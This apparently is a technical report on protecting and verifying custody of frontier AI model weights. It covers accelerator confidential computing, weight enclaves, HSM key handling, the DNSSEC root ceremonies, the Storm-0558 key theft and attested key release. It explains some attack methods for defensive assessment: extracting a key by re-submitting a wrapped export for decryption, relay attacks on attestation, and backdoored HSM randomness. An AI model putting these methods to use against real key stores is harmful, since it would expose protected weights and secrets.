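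Nvidia also disables the counters that show how efficiently a chip is working, since an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. A development mode restores them, but engineers still have less information when they try to find out why a protected run is slow.

Nvidia's 2026 benchmark, *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, covers only running a finished model, where throughput fell by 1 to 7.5 percent. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack from the company's next generation, Rubin, in which 72 accelerators, 36 main processors and the links between them form one protected domain, and claims "near-unencrypted performance". VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer this protection for a whole rack, but leaves open whether the attestation claims will hold up in production. The racks have since entered production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters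 production for agentic AI factories* (2026) lists Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing.

Rubin would extend the protected group from 8 chips to 72, which should help protect the heaviest traffic. The largest training runs need many such racks, so the connections between racks still need protection. Labs also train on other companies' chips, and Jang found no comparable protection on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

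### Why GuardAIn's 0.16 percent may not carry over

*GuardAIn*, by Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, reports a much lower figure for a TEE they designed for Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator. The design doesn't require trust in the server. The accelerator cuts off the server's access to its memory, checks that it has received the approved sequence of operations, and only then decrypts the model. For training, the developer compiles the forward pass, backward pass and update into one fixed sequence in advance. GuardAIn slowed the training of a 162-million-parameter language model by 0.16 percent.

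That experiment used a single chip, so it avoided the main overhead, which is encrypting traffic between chips. Dhar and colleagues call this an unsolved limitation and say the traffic would need dedicated encryption hardware. By their figures, the link between two of these chips carries 480 gigabits (60 gigabytes) a second, while the general-purpose cores that GuardAIn uses for encryption manage 6.1 gigabytes a second at best and about 1.6 on large blocks of data. Even at the best rate, encryption would be about ten times too slow to keep the link full.

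The model was also tiny. An Ascend 910A has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for the full training state of about 2.3 billion parameters at 14 bytes each. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 400 of these chips just to hold its training state. Dhar and colleagues avoided training larger models because of the expense. Their result is good evidence that isolating one chip adds little overhead, but almost no evidence about the overhead in a frontier run.

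### Weight Enclaves

Another approach is to accept that the weights must exist in plaintext somewhere and to isolate that place. Thiergart and colleagues do this with the Weight Enclaves of the SL5 draft standard. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens inside an enclave, including training, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. Hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave, as it does at RAND's SL4.

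These rules would affect researchers' daily work. The draft bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so a researcher trying a new way of examining the model must write the program elsewhere and wait for it to be tested and signed before running it. Two people must approve operations on the weights. The enclave's outward connection has limited bandwidth, so the draft suggests summarising results inside the enclave or removing the model's written-out reasoning from its answers. Experiments that AI models design and run themselves take place outside the enclave, in confined environments where code can skip the full human review.

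Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests a milder version of the same idea. Developers would do their ordinary work through interfaces that the company can harden, so that fewer people could access the weights on their own.

Training across several sites is affected most. No network may connect two enclaves directly, so anything too large for the outward limit has to be carried between facilities on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make distributed training infeasible. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that sites exchange gradients once a day by carrying disks between them. Ordinary training combines gradients at every step, and a day contains about 6,000 steps at the 14 seconds a step that Asad and Grunseid measured without encryption. The draft leaves open whether long-distance connections could ever be secure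 enough to replace the disks.

An enclave's data limit could give an inspector useful evidence, but only if someone independent of the lab controlled the limit and searched what left the building from the first training step. Even then, the lab could legitimately send out the whole model on encrypted disks, and anyone with the keys to those disks could read it.

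## Creating and storing keys in hardware security modules

Once checkpoints and disks are encrypted, controlling the weights depends on controlling the keys. In the running example, the lab keeps its wrapping key in an HSM, so the regulator's ledger begins with one key in one device. That entry is of little use unless the regulator has good reason to think that nobody has another copy of the key.

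### How an HSM makes and uses a key

An HSM is usually a card in a server or a box in a rack, with its own processor, memory and sensors. Banks use them to check card PINs. To create the wrapping key *K*, the device works through four steps:

1. A circuit measures physical noise, such as tiny irregularities in the timing of an oscillator, and converts it into random bits.
2. A random number generator takes those bits as its seed and produces the 256 bits of *K*.
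3. The HSM encrypts *K* for storage and attaches a set of attributes, which determine whether *K* can encrypt data, wrap other keys or leave the device.
4. It gives the lab's software a handle, a label for referring to *K* without knowing its value.

"Non-exportable" is one of these attributes. To unwrap the data key, the lab's server logs in and sends the wrapped key *B* with the handle of *K*. The HSM's firmware checks that this user may use *K* for unwrapping, then unwraps *B* internally. If the user asks for *K* itself, the firmware rejects the request. This restriction is a rule in software, because the bits of *K* are in the device's memory and different firmware could output them.

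The HSM has sensors that detect signs of physical attack, such as drilling, extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages. When a sensor triggers, the device erases its secrets, a process called zeroization. It can do this very quickly if it has encrypted all its stored keys under one master key, because it then needs to erase only the master key. Zeroization works well against a burglar who steals the device, but it doesn't stop someone with a valid login.

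### What FIPS 140-3 requires

The main standard for HSMs is FIPS 140-3, which the US government adopted in 2019. *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Cooper and Schaffer, 2019) sets out four levels of increasing security and eleven areas of requirements, from user authentication to physical protection. The table summarizes the parts of an overview by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) that are most relevant to custody.

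| Level | Physical protection | Operators | Moving keys in or out by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Separate roles | Plaintext allowed |
| 2 | Opaque enclosure that shows signs of tampering | Log in by role or as individuals | Plaintext allowed |
| 3 | Strong enclosure that responds when someone opens a cover or door, and resists probing | Log in as individuals | Encrypted, over a trusted channel, or split into parts |
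| 4 | Complete envelope that detects and responds to intrusion, with protection against induced faults | Log in with several factors | Same as Level 3 |

A later summary by atsec (2020) lists further changes from the previous version of the standard. For example, tamper seals at Levels 3 and 4 must have unique identifiers, and a full erasure at Level 4 must return the device to its factory state.

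A custodian would presumably want Level 3 or 4. Thiergart and colleagues set Level 3 as the minimum for the devices that encrypt traffic between a lab's facilities. But even Level 4 allows keys to leave the device if they are encrypted or split into parts, so a lab could have exported every key from an HSM certified at Level 4.

### What a certificate covers

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the validation programme together. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), the manufacturer chooses an accredited laboratory, which tests the device and checks its source code and documentation. The two agencies then review the laboratory's report and issue the certificate.

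The certificate applies only to specific versions of a device. Buyers have to check for themselves that they received one of those versions, and any change made outside the validation process voids the validation. When the manufacturer fixes a security flaw, a custodian may therefore have to choose between leaving the flaw in place and running the HSM outside its certificate until the agencies approve the new firmware.

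FIPS 140-3 makes the version easier to check, since every device must be able to report a name and version number that match the validation records. However, an HSM with malicious firmware could report any name and version number its programmer chose.

The programme doesn't examine the lab's own unit, how the lab has configured it or who has the passwords. NIST also warns that it doesn't assure that a larger product uses a validated component correctly, and that "compliant" means only that the vendor believes its product meets the standard. The programme doesn't assess the supply chain either. NIST's *Validated Modules* leaves buyers to consider a supplier's reliability, reputation and ownership, which are among the first things a rival state would ask about.

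Certificates normally move to a "historical" list after five years. US agencies should not choose a device on that list for new systems, though NIST has not revoked its validation. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 to the list. A treaty that required current certificates would need a rule for HSMs that still work when their certificates become historical.

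### Key attestation

Some HSMs can sign a statement that identifies an individual key and lists its attributes. They sign it with an attestation key that the manufacturer installs at the factory and vouches for, as with an accelerator. Because the statement describes a particular key, it is much closer to what the regulator needs than a certificate for a type of device.

The regulator has to read the key's attributes carefully. Suppose the lab creates *K* on a laptop, saves a copy, loads *K* into the HSM and only then marks it non-exportable. The HSM can truthfully attest that *K* is non-exportable, even though the lab still has a copy. PKCS #11, a widely used programming interface for HSMs, therefore has separate attributes for whether the device generated the key and whether the key has ever been exportable. A regulator should check both. Even then, some products treat cloning a key to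 another HSM separately from exporting it, so a key that has "never been exportable" may have several working clones.

The attestation also has to cover the key that decrypts the weights. In the running example, this is the data key *D*, which the lab generates outside the HSM before wrapping it with *K*. Even a flawless attestation for *K* would give the regulator no information about copies of *D*. The lab would do better to generate *D* in the HSM too, and to encrypt the weights with a program that the regulator has checked, because otherwise the lab could attest to one key and use another.

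### The DNSSEC root as a working model

The internet already has a public system for looking after an important key. The domain name system (DNS) converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures so that computers can detect forged answers. The chain of signatures starts from one key pair, the root key signing key (KSK). Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the internet coordination body ICANN, keeps the private key in HSMs at two or more sites and uses it in ceremonies, usually four times a year.

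PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to take part before anyone can use the key. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, and two safe controllers open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then use their own physical keys to open deposit boxes containing the credentials that activate the HSM. The officers come from the wider internet community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) publishes the PIN for all the smartcards, 11223344, so the protection depends on who holds the cards and who has to be in the room.

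PTI designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a dishonest group able to act together is below one in a million, if 5 percent of trusted people are dishonest. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 percent. The chance that at least one of two safe controllers is dishonest is 9.75 percent, and there are two such pairs. With one administrator and one witness at 5 percent each, the product is

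0.0038 × 0.0975² × 0.05² ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁸,

or about one in 11 million.

This multiplication assumes that each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's. That is reasonable for volunteers from different organisations. It would be a bad assumption for seven employees of one AI lab whose management had decided to keep a secret copy, since one instruction could corrupt all seven. A lab that copied the ceremony but filled the roles with its own staff would lose most of its value as evidence. (How states might divide these roles is a separate problem.)

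PTI, which operates the internet registry functions known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), also lets outsiders watch its key ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* provides the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, the HSM's audit log, and the signing computer's operating system with that system's cryptographic fingerprint for the ceremony in El Segundo, California, on 11 February 2026. A separate script and set of recordings cover the acceptance test of a new HSM.

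The records cover a key's whole life. According to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff generated the current key, KSK-2024, in April 2024 and imported it at the second site that July. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* lists its publication in January 2025 and its scheduled takeover on 11 October 2026. The change went ahead as planned, although ICANN received reports of effects on some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. ICANN plans to revoke the old key in January 2027, and the ceremony calendar lists its deletion for April. PTI had generated an earlier replacement, KSK-2023, and imported it at both sites, but abandoned it before it entered service because the model of HSM holding it was reaching the end of its life.

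A ceremony like this is good evidence of who took part, what script they followed and which HSM they used. However, the cameras cannot record what happens inside the HSM, and an operator could conduct a flawless ceremony for one key while using an undeclared key elsewhere. PTI has little reason to do that, but a lab might have a strong incentive.

PTI can gather people for a ceremony four times a year, but a data centre may need keys whenever it restarts an accelerator. A lab could hold ceremonies to create *K* and change its policy, and let software handle the daily requests. The regulator would then depend on the HSM's logs to learn most of what happened between ceremonies.

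### Logs and seals

PTI's staff review the audit logs after every ceremony, keep them on site for at least a year and archive them for at least ten more. They store one copy away from the signing system. The most valuable log for the regulator would be one that the HSM itself signs and numbers, so that nobody could remove an entry from the middle without leaving a gap. The regulator would also need to collect copies regularly, because a lab that controlled the only copy could delete the latest entries or claim to have lost the log.

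A complete log records how often the lab used *K* in that HSM and under which login. It doesn't identify the person using the login, and it contains nothing about a clone of *K* in another HSM.

Tamper seals help show whether someone has physically accessed a device. PTI puts backup devices in signed bags with serial numbers before they leave the secure facility. If couriers lose the chain of custody during distribution, PTI treats the key as compromised and never puts it into service. An intact bag is good evidence that nobody removed the device, if someone independent recorded the number and the bag is not a counterfeit. A seal on a working HSM is weaker evidence, since anyone with network access and a login can use the keys without touching the device.

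### How a key can still get out

Keys most commonly leave an HSM as backups. If an HSM could never copy its keys, a hardware failure would mean permanently losing everything encrypted under them. RAND accepts that risk at its highest security level, but most operators don't. PTI's older HSMs export the root key, encrypted under a master key, onto smartcards. Its newer ones clone the key to four backup HSMs, two for each of its two sites. Outside volunteers hold seven recovery shares, and PTI needs five of them to rebuild the key that protects a backup. Each volunteer must prove once a year that they still have their share, but this cannot prove that nobody has copied it.

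A regulator's ledger would therefore need to list every clone, encrypted backup and recovery share, and to cover whatever determines which other HSMs can receive a clone. If the lab could admit a new HSM to that group by itself, it could make another working copy of the key in a building the regulator had never visited.

Keys can also leave under the protection of another key, and here the rules can fail even though the HSM does exactly what it should. Suppose the HSM allows *D* to leave only when encrypted under a second key, *W*. If an administrator created *W* outside and imported it, he can decrypt the export at home. If the HSM created *W* itself, he may still succeed if *W* has permission both to wrap keys and to decrypt ordinary data:

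1. He asks the HSM to export *D* wrapped under *W*, and receives Enc(*W*, *D*).
2. He sends the same bytes back as if they were an ordinary encrypted message, and asks the HSM to decrypt them with *W*.
3. The HSM returns *D* in plaintext.

Every command was allowed. The lab can prevent this by giving each key a single purpose and allowing *D* to be exported only under approved wrapping keys. The regulator then also has to check the attributes of the wrapping keys and of any keys that can in turn export them.

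Depending on the product, administrators may be able to change such rules by adding users, lowering the number of people needed for an operation or installing new firmware. Someone who can do this doesn't need to steal the key, as in the policy-editing attack described earlier. PTI's policy committee, whose members come from PTI and ICANN, can amend its written practices with immediate effect in an emergency. But it still cannot activate an HSM without three outside officers, because the device enforces that threshold. For model weights, rules that the HSM enforces are also much stronger evidence than rules in a handbook.

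The manufacturer is the hardest party to check because it writes the firmware, installs the attestation key and designs the source of randomness. Weakening the randomness would be particularly hard to detect. If the 256 bits of *K* were calculated from a secret 40-bit seed, they would look random in every ordinary test, but the manufacturer could find *K* by trying about 10¹² possibilities, which takes 18 minutes at a billion per second. *K* would never have left the HSM, and the attestation and audit log would show nothing wrong.

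In 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, and read messages from many of the countries that used its machines. A state joining an AI agreement would therefore have good reason to distrust an HSM made by a rival's industry, even a certified one.

For connections between facilities, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Keys can similarly be generated with HSMs from two suppliers. If each HSM generates 256 random bits and a third device combines them bit by bit, the result is unpredictable as long as at least one supplier was honest and kept its contribution secret. The parties still have to trust the combining device.

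### Storm-0558

A 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service showed how hard it can be to find out what happened to a key. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that the US government links to China, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer accounts. Because of a separate flaw, Microsoft's business email service also accepted tokens signed with that key. According to a 2024 review by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the intruders got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

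The State Department detected the intrusion in its own mail logs and alerted Microsoft. The company investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, ranging from an insider who stole it at its creation to an adversary with a quantum computer. In September 2023 it published the explanation it considered most probable, which was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and left the key in a diagnostic file. By this account, staff then moved the file to the corporate network, where the intruders later broke into an engineer's account. Microsoft no longer had logs that could confirm the theft, and in March 2024 it added that it had not found any crash file containing the key. The review board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

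Under the crash theory, the key was in a server's ordinary memory. A key that had never left an HSM could not have ended up in the crash file, and the intruders would have had to send the HSM a request for every token they forged. Microsoft could then have compared the tokens in circulation with the HSM's log. In September 2024 the company reported that it now generates and stores these signing keys in HSMs and replaces them automatically.

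Microsoft wanted this key to stay secret and had a strong incentive to find the leak. A regulator investigating a lab would start with less access, and the owner might prefer the leak to stay hidden. The regulator would also be less likely to get a warning, because the forged tokens left traces in the victims' mail logs, but someone can decrypt a stolen model on his own machines without sending anything to anyone.

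### Why the data key has to leave

HSMs handle small secrets and are far too slow for model weights. An HSM that could decrypt 10,000 pieces of 4 kilobytes every second would take about seven hours to decrypt the one-terabyte model, while an ordinary processor core would take little more than a minute. To generate text, accelerators may read the weights from their memory many times a second. Even a very fast HSM would not solve the problem, because it would have to send the decrypted weights to the accelerators as plaintext.

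So either the plaintext or the data key has to leave the HSM, and designers nearly always let the key out. In the prototype by Bartock and colleagues, the key management system returns the model's decryption key to a key broker, which encrypts it for the machine that has passed attestation. This means the broker briefly handles the data key itself. An HSM could avoid this by unwrapping *D* and re-encrypting it for the accelerator internally, but *D* would still leave the HSM and end up in the accelerator.

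When a lab describes its keys as non-exportable, it therefore usually means the wrapping keys, so the guarantee is much weaker than it is for the DNSSEC root. PTI's key makes signatures, and each new signature requires the HSM, so someone who got access for an hour could sign only what he had prepared for that hour, though he could prepare a lot. With *K*, an attacker needs only one request to obtain *D*, and can then decrypt every copy of *C* without contacting the HSM again or adding to its log.

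The regulator can use the HSM's log to see how many times *D* was sent out, and to which machines if the HSM itself encrypts *D* for each accelerator. Once *D* is sent, its safety depends on the accelerators. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to have their own secure key storage. Today, a lab could keep *K* in a Level 4 HSM behind several locked doors and send *D* to thousands of chips that nobody has certified to resist a determined owner with a laboratory.

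## Releasing a key to an attested accelerator

Because the data key *D* has to leave the HSM, a key broker must decide which machines may receive it. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest describes this decision in unusual detail. In the running example, the lab is the model's builder, the data centre is the customer, and an independent custodian runs the broker.

### The exchange step by step

Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation and Pogorelec's account describe an exchange with seven steps:

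1. The lab and the custodian sign the manifest, which identifies the encrypted weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that the broker may accept. The custodian sets the broker to trust this particular manifest. Otherwise the data centre could write a more permissive policy, sign it with its own keys and present it with valid signatures.
2. The data centre starts its model server, which asks for the key. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number *N* that it will accept only once. This blocks replay, in which an attacker records evidence from an approved machine and submits it again after altering the machine.
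3. Inside its TEE, the server creates a temporary key pair, with a public key *T* and a private key *t* that stays in the TEE.
4. The main processor signs a statement that covers *N*, *T* and the measurement *m* of the server's software. If the policy requires it, the GPU also signs evidence of its own identity and state. This prevents the data centre from pairing a genuine processor with an accelerator whose protection is off.
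5. The broker checks the evidence. Tracing the certificates back to the manufacturer exposes a simulated chip, and the revocation list exposes chips that the manufacturer no longer trusts. Comparing *m* with the manifest exposes altered software.
6. The broker encrypts *D* with *T* and sends the result. This blocks relay attacks, in which an attacker passes off another machine's evidence as his own.
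7. The server recovers *D* with *t*, reads the ciphertext *C* from ordinary storage and decrypts it in protected memory. An administrator who copies the disk gets only ciphertext.

If any check fails, the broker sends no key. A server that passes must renew its permission at set intervals, or stop serving and erase *D*.

### Relay attacks and channel binding

A relay can pass every check in step 5. Suppose an intruder in the data centre has an ordinary server and wants *D*. He asks the broker for a challenge, forwards *N* to an approved machine, collects its evidence and passes that to the broker. The evidence is fresh, the certificates are valid and the measurement is on the list. If the broker then sent *D* over the same connection, the intruder would receive it.

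The manifest prevents this by putting *T* inside the signed evidence, a technique called channel binding. In simplified form, the approved machine sends

*E* = Sign(*a*; *N*, *m*, *T*),

where *a* is the processor's attestation key, and the broker answers

*R* = Enc(*T*, *D*).

The intruder can relay both messages but cannot open *R*, because *t* is in the approved machine's TEE. If he replaces *T* with his own public key, the signature no longer matches. He can still keep the model from starting by dropping the messages, but he doesn't learn *D*.

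The GPU's evidence needs a similar link to the machine. Otherwise, an attacker might send *N* to a GPU in another building and attach its signed response to the processor's statement. To prevent this, the software on the main processor has to open its own encrypted session with the accelerator and confirm that the chip at the other end is the one that signed the evidence. Intel, which runs a service for checking attestations, considers joint evidence from both chips more secure than GPU evidence alone, because the processor's TEE establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.

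In practice, the broker often releases *D* to the main processor, which attests to the accelerator. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for virtual machines, for example, the key goes into a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the host computer cannot read. An attacker who breaks the processor's TEE can therefore get the key without compromising the accelerator.

### Passing data between accelerators

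A one-terabyte model needs several accelerators, which have to exchange data securely once the weights are loaded. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how flexHEG devices could set up this exchange without relying on the main processor. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which others. Each device's secure processor then looks up its recipients' public keys, generates a random session key for its outgoing traffic, and encrypts that key for each recipient.

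The lookup can use a table stored on the device or an outside authority that approves the list of recipients and supplies their public keys. With an outside authority, a regulator could see a cluster's layout and refuse to approve it before the model ran there, but every cluster would depend on the authority being available.

Petrie and Aarne use one session key per sender, instead of one per pair of devices, because AI workloads often send the same data to many chips. But a single compromised recipient can read everything the sender transmits under that key and forge messages from the sender. They suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of their past traffic with their private keys. These signatures would expose forgeries but not stop the compromised device from reading the weights it receives.

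### Nvidia's requirements for customers' machines

NVIDIA's reference architecture for running proprietary models on customer-operated machines, last updated in June 2026, specifies much the same exchange as the manifest. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* lists five components: a measured virtual machine image, a processor and GPU in confidential mode, a service that verifies attestations, a key-management service, and logging. The evidence must include a fresh challenge and cover both chips, the image, the launch configuration and the firmware. Keys must stay out of storage that the host can read, and the system must refuse to release a key if anything fails to match.

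The two designs differ most in who sets the policy. Both the builder and the custodian must sign the manifest, whereas Nvidia lets the model provider set the policy. Nvidia's approach suits a company protecting its own property, but a regulator would need the custodian's signature too, because otherwise the lab could approve new software by itself.

The manifest also ties the transport key to the attestation, whereas Nvidia's flow calls only for "a secure channel" into the virtual machine. A regulator would therefore have to check how each product builds that channel.

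Nvidia's logging requirement would help a regulator more directly. The system must log attestations and key releases, so a regulator could read the log to learn which machines had received *D*. The log must not record prompts, responses, weights, keys or customer data. Under the same guide's trust model, the authority that releases keys cannot, by default, administer the host or the virtual machine. The data centre's operator never gets plaintext weights, but it can still switch the machine off or block the network.

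A second version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* covers Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. Its verifier also checks the runtime policy, since approved software could otherwise run under settings that weaken its protection. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* gives an example of a restricted image that disables remote login by SSH and has no administrator command line. These restrictions block the easiest ways for staff to log in and copy the weights. Operators must register the image's fingerprint before the image can receive a production key.

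### What developers have tested

The manifest's public example tests a small part of the exchange. In a run that Siddique describes for the Agentic AI Foundation, using version 0.28.2 of the software kit, the broker accepted both signatures on the manifest and released a placeholder key for the approved measurement. When he then submitted a measurement representing modified software, the broker refused to release the key because that measurement was not on the list. The hardware evidence was synthetic, so the example did not test whether a TEE keeps secrets or whether sealing *D* to *T* defeats a relay.

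Pogorelec divides the 91 checks in the public test suite into four successive levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the release decision, custody while the model runs, and models derived from other models. The reference software passes all of them, but the suite uses synthetic root certificates and skips cryptographic verification of GPU evidence. A pass is therefore good evidence that the program follows its own rules, but no evidence that it would correctly read a real accelerator's certificate.

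OPAQUE's reported run on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers goes further. The company also says that two independent builds of the software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. A regulator would want such reproducible builds, but two builds of the same source can still contain the same mistake. An implementation written by another team from the specification alone would better test whether the specification is clear and complete. No such implementation appears to have been published by early December 2026.

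The underlying exchange has a longer record of use outside the manifest. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* includes a version by Fortanix, a security company whose software handles attestation and key release. This version was validated on Dell servers with AMD processors and RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA also names commercial users, including Dell and SpaceXAI, which protect model weights on customers' premises, and Deepgram, which does the same for voice models.

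These deployments make it very likely that the exchange works when nobody attacks it. They are weaker evidence that it works for frontier models. An RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would need at least eleven of them, and NVIDIA's *Sizing and Performance* excludes multi-server deployments on platforms that do not support confidential computing between servers.

### Estimating the cost of encryption

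Attestation happens mainly at startup, so its overhead is spread over everything the server does afterwards. Encrypting data requires computation for as long as the model runs. Petrie and Aarne estimate how much for an H100 that uses AES with 256-bit keys. The cipher applies 14 rounds of about four operations to each byte, which they round to 50 operations. Authentication, which detects changes to the data, adds another 25, for a total of 75 operations per byte.

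The H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. For traffic between chips at 900 gigabytes a second, the share is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%.

The same calculation gives the other two rows:

| Traffic | Gigabytes per second | Operations per second for encryption | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between accelerators (NVLink) | 900 | 6.75 × 10¹³ | 3.4% |
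| Between accelerator and its memory | 3,000 | 2.25 × 10¹⁴ | 11.4% |
| Between accelerator and main processor (PCIe) | 128 | 9.6 × 10¹² | 0.5% |

Petrie and Aarne's answer of about 0.5 percent for PCIe is correct for the bandwidth of 128 gigabytes a second that they give elsewhere. Their printed calculation mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth of 3,000 gigabytes a second, which would give 11 percent.

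These are order-of-magnitude figures. An H100 could not simply divert 3 percent of its work to encryption, because most of its 8-bit capacity is in circuits that multiply matrices, while AES mainly looks up values in tables and combines bits. The estimate is more useful as a rough guide to the extra circuitry, power or board space that a dedicated encryption engine would need, which by this estimate is modest.

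The 11 percent figure for memory is hypothetical on Nvidia's current chips, because Hopper and Blackwell accelerators do not encrypt their own high-bandwidth memory (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). A regime worried about owners probing that memory might consider encryption worth the overhead, but it would need new chips.

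### Measured slowdowns

Nvidia's benchmark on its B300 accelerators, which found the losses of 1 to 7.5 percent mentioned earlier, used the 397-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.5. Nvidia claims 98 percent of normal performance in the headline, but only two of the fourteen combinations of load and prompt length it tested reached that level, and throughput fell by 3.9 percent on average.

Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI services, compared the same workloads with protection on and off and found much larger losses with some software. In the table, "adapted" means that engineers had changed the serving software to run well in confidential mode.

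| Source | Model and accelerators | Serving software | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Qwen 3.5, B300 | SGLang, adapted | 32 requests at once, 8,192-token prompts | 1.0% |
| NVIDIA | Qwen 3.5, B300 | SGLang, adapted | 128 requests, 1,024-token prompts | 7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, one B300 | vLLM, not adapted | 8 requests, 8,192-token prompts | 11% |
| Verma and Drean | Gemma 4 31B, one B300 | vLLM, not adapted | 8 requests, 128-token prompts | 22% |
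| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, not adapted | 32 requests, long prompts | 30% |
| Verma and Drean | Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | vLLM, not adapted | 1 request, short prompt | 48% |

Most of this loss comes from moving commands and data, and very little from the model's arithmetic. The PCIe link causes much of the loss, although it should be the easiest link to encrypt according to the flexHEG estimate. In confidential mode the GPU cannot read the main processor's private memory directly, so the processor encrypts data in software and copies it to a shared staging area, called a bounce buffer, where the GPU collects it. On a B300, issuing one command to the GPU took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and each step of text generation can involve hundreds or thousands of commands unless the software records them as a group.

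After each token, the GPU sends a small result back to the processor, which normally does other work during the transfer. In confidential mode, the transfer can make the processor stop and wait, which leaves the GPU idle and adds to the delay before the next token. SGLang and Nvidia's serving software, TensorRT-LLM, avoid this by giving the transfer to a separate worker. With adapted software, Verma and Drean measured added delays as low as about 1 percent per token.

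Traffic between accelerators has its own fixed delay. Each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. Hopper doesn't encrypt this link, so encryption cannot be the main cause. If a model has 60 layers and its chips combine their results twice per layer, the 120 exchanges would add 1.2 to 1.8 milliseconds to every token on Blackwell. That is a 12 to 18 percent slowdown if a token normally takes 10 milliseconds. Splitting the model across fewer chips reduces the number of exchanges, and serving more requests together spreads the delay over more tokens.

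Protection also slows startup. At Verma and Drean's best transfer speeds, loading the one-terabyte model through a single link would take about 18 seconds without protection and 67 seconds with it. If the software kept using the method that is fastest without protection, loading with protection would take between 91 and 250 seconds. The delay would matter little in a data centre unless restarts were frequent.

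Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per setting, so small differences in their figures mean little. The large gap between adapted and unadapted software is more convincing, partly because Nvidia made the same kinds of changes to get its low figures. Tinfoil's high figures are also more credible because it has a commercial interest in making the performance loss from confidential computing look small. For a large lab that can adapt its software, a single-digit percentage loss seems realistic at normal loads. Performance loss is therefore a weak objection to releasing keys only to attested machines, at least for running finished models.

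### What a correct attestation leaves unproved

If the chip's attestation key is still secret, a successful exchange shows that a genuine chip with an approved measurement requested the key. The approved software could still leak the weights, so a regulator would have to review every way data can leave the program, including through diagnostic tools and backup features, and check whether the key could leak as well as the weights.

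NVIDIA explicitly says that its design does not protect against a malicious image supplied by the model provider. A regulator cannot exclude that threat, because it is inspecting the lab that writes the image. NVIDIA suggests that parties can usually agree on signed files and measured builds without seeing all of each other's source code, but that high-assurance deployments may need source review, outside audits or reproducible builds. A regime meant to constrain the lab would need all three.

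Approved software can also have flaws. If a specially written request lets an attacker run his own commands inside the model server, he can read the plaintext weights there, even if the server started with the approved measurement. The broker will already have released the key. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the risks that its design doesn't cover, along with side channels, physical attacks and a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. A dishonest administrator might not need to forge the two signatures if he could change which manifest the broker trusts.

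The broker also depends on the chipmaker to define an acceptable GPU. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that a verifier compares the chip's evidence with reference measurements signed by Nvidia. The comparison can run on Nvidia's servers or locally, but a local check still relies on those signed values. When Intel's service checks a GPU, it forwards the evidence to Nvidia and copies the verified result into its own report, so Intel's report is not an independent check of the GPU. To reduce this dependence, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring a factory publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that others can compare the tables.

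Outsiders also have difficulty checking what the measured firmware does. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's GPU protection, found that the protection encrypts the content of certain messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor but not the data describing the message queue. The study calls the protection a major advance but notes that proprietary components still make security analysis difficult. When Verma and Drean tried to trace the fixed delay between chips, they too could not see inside Nvidia's firmware. A regulator can use a matching measurement to confirm that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved, but this gives limited assurance to a state that doesn't trust Nvidia.

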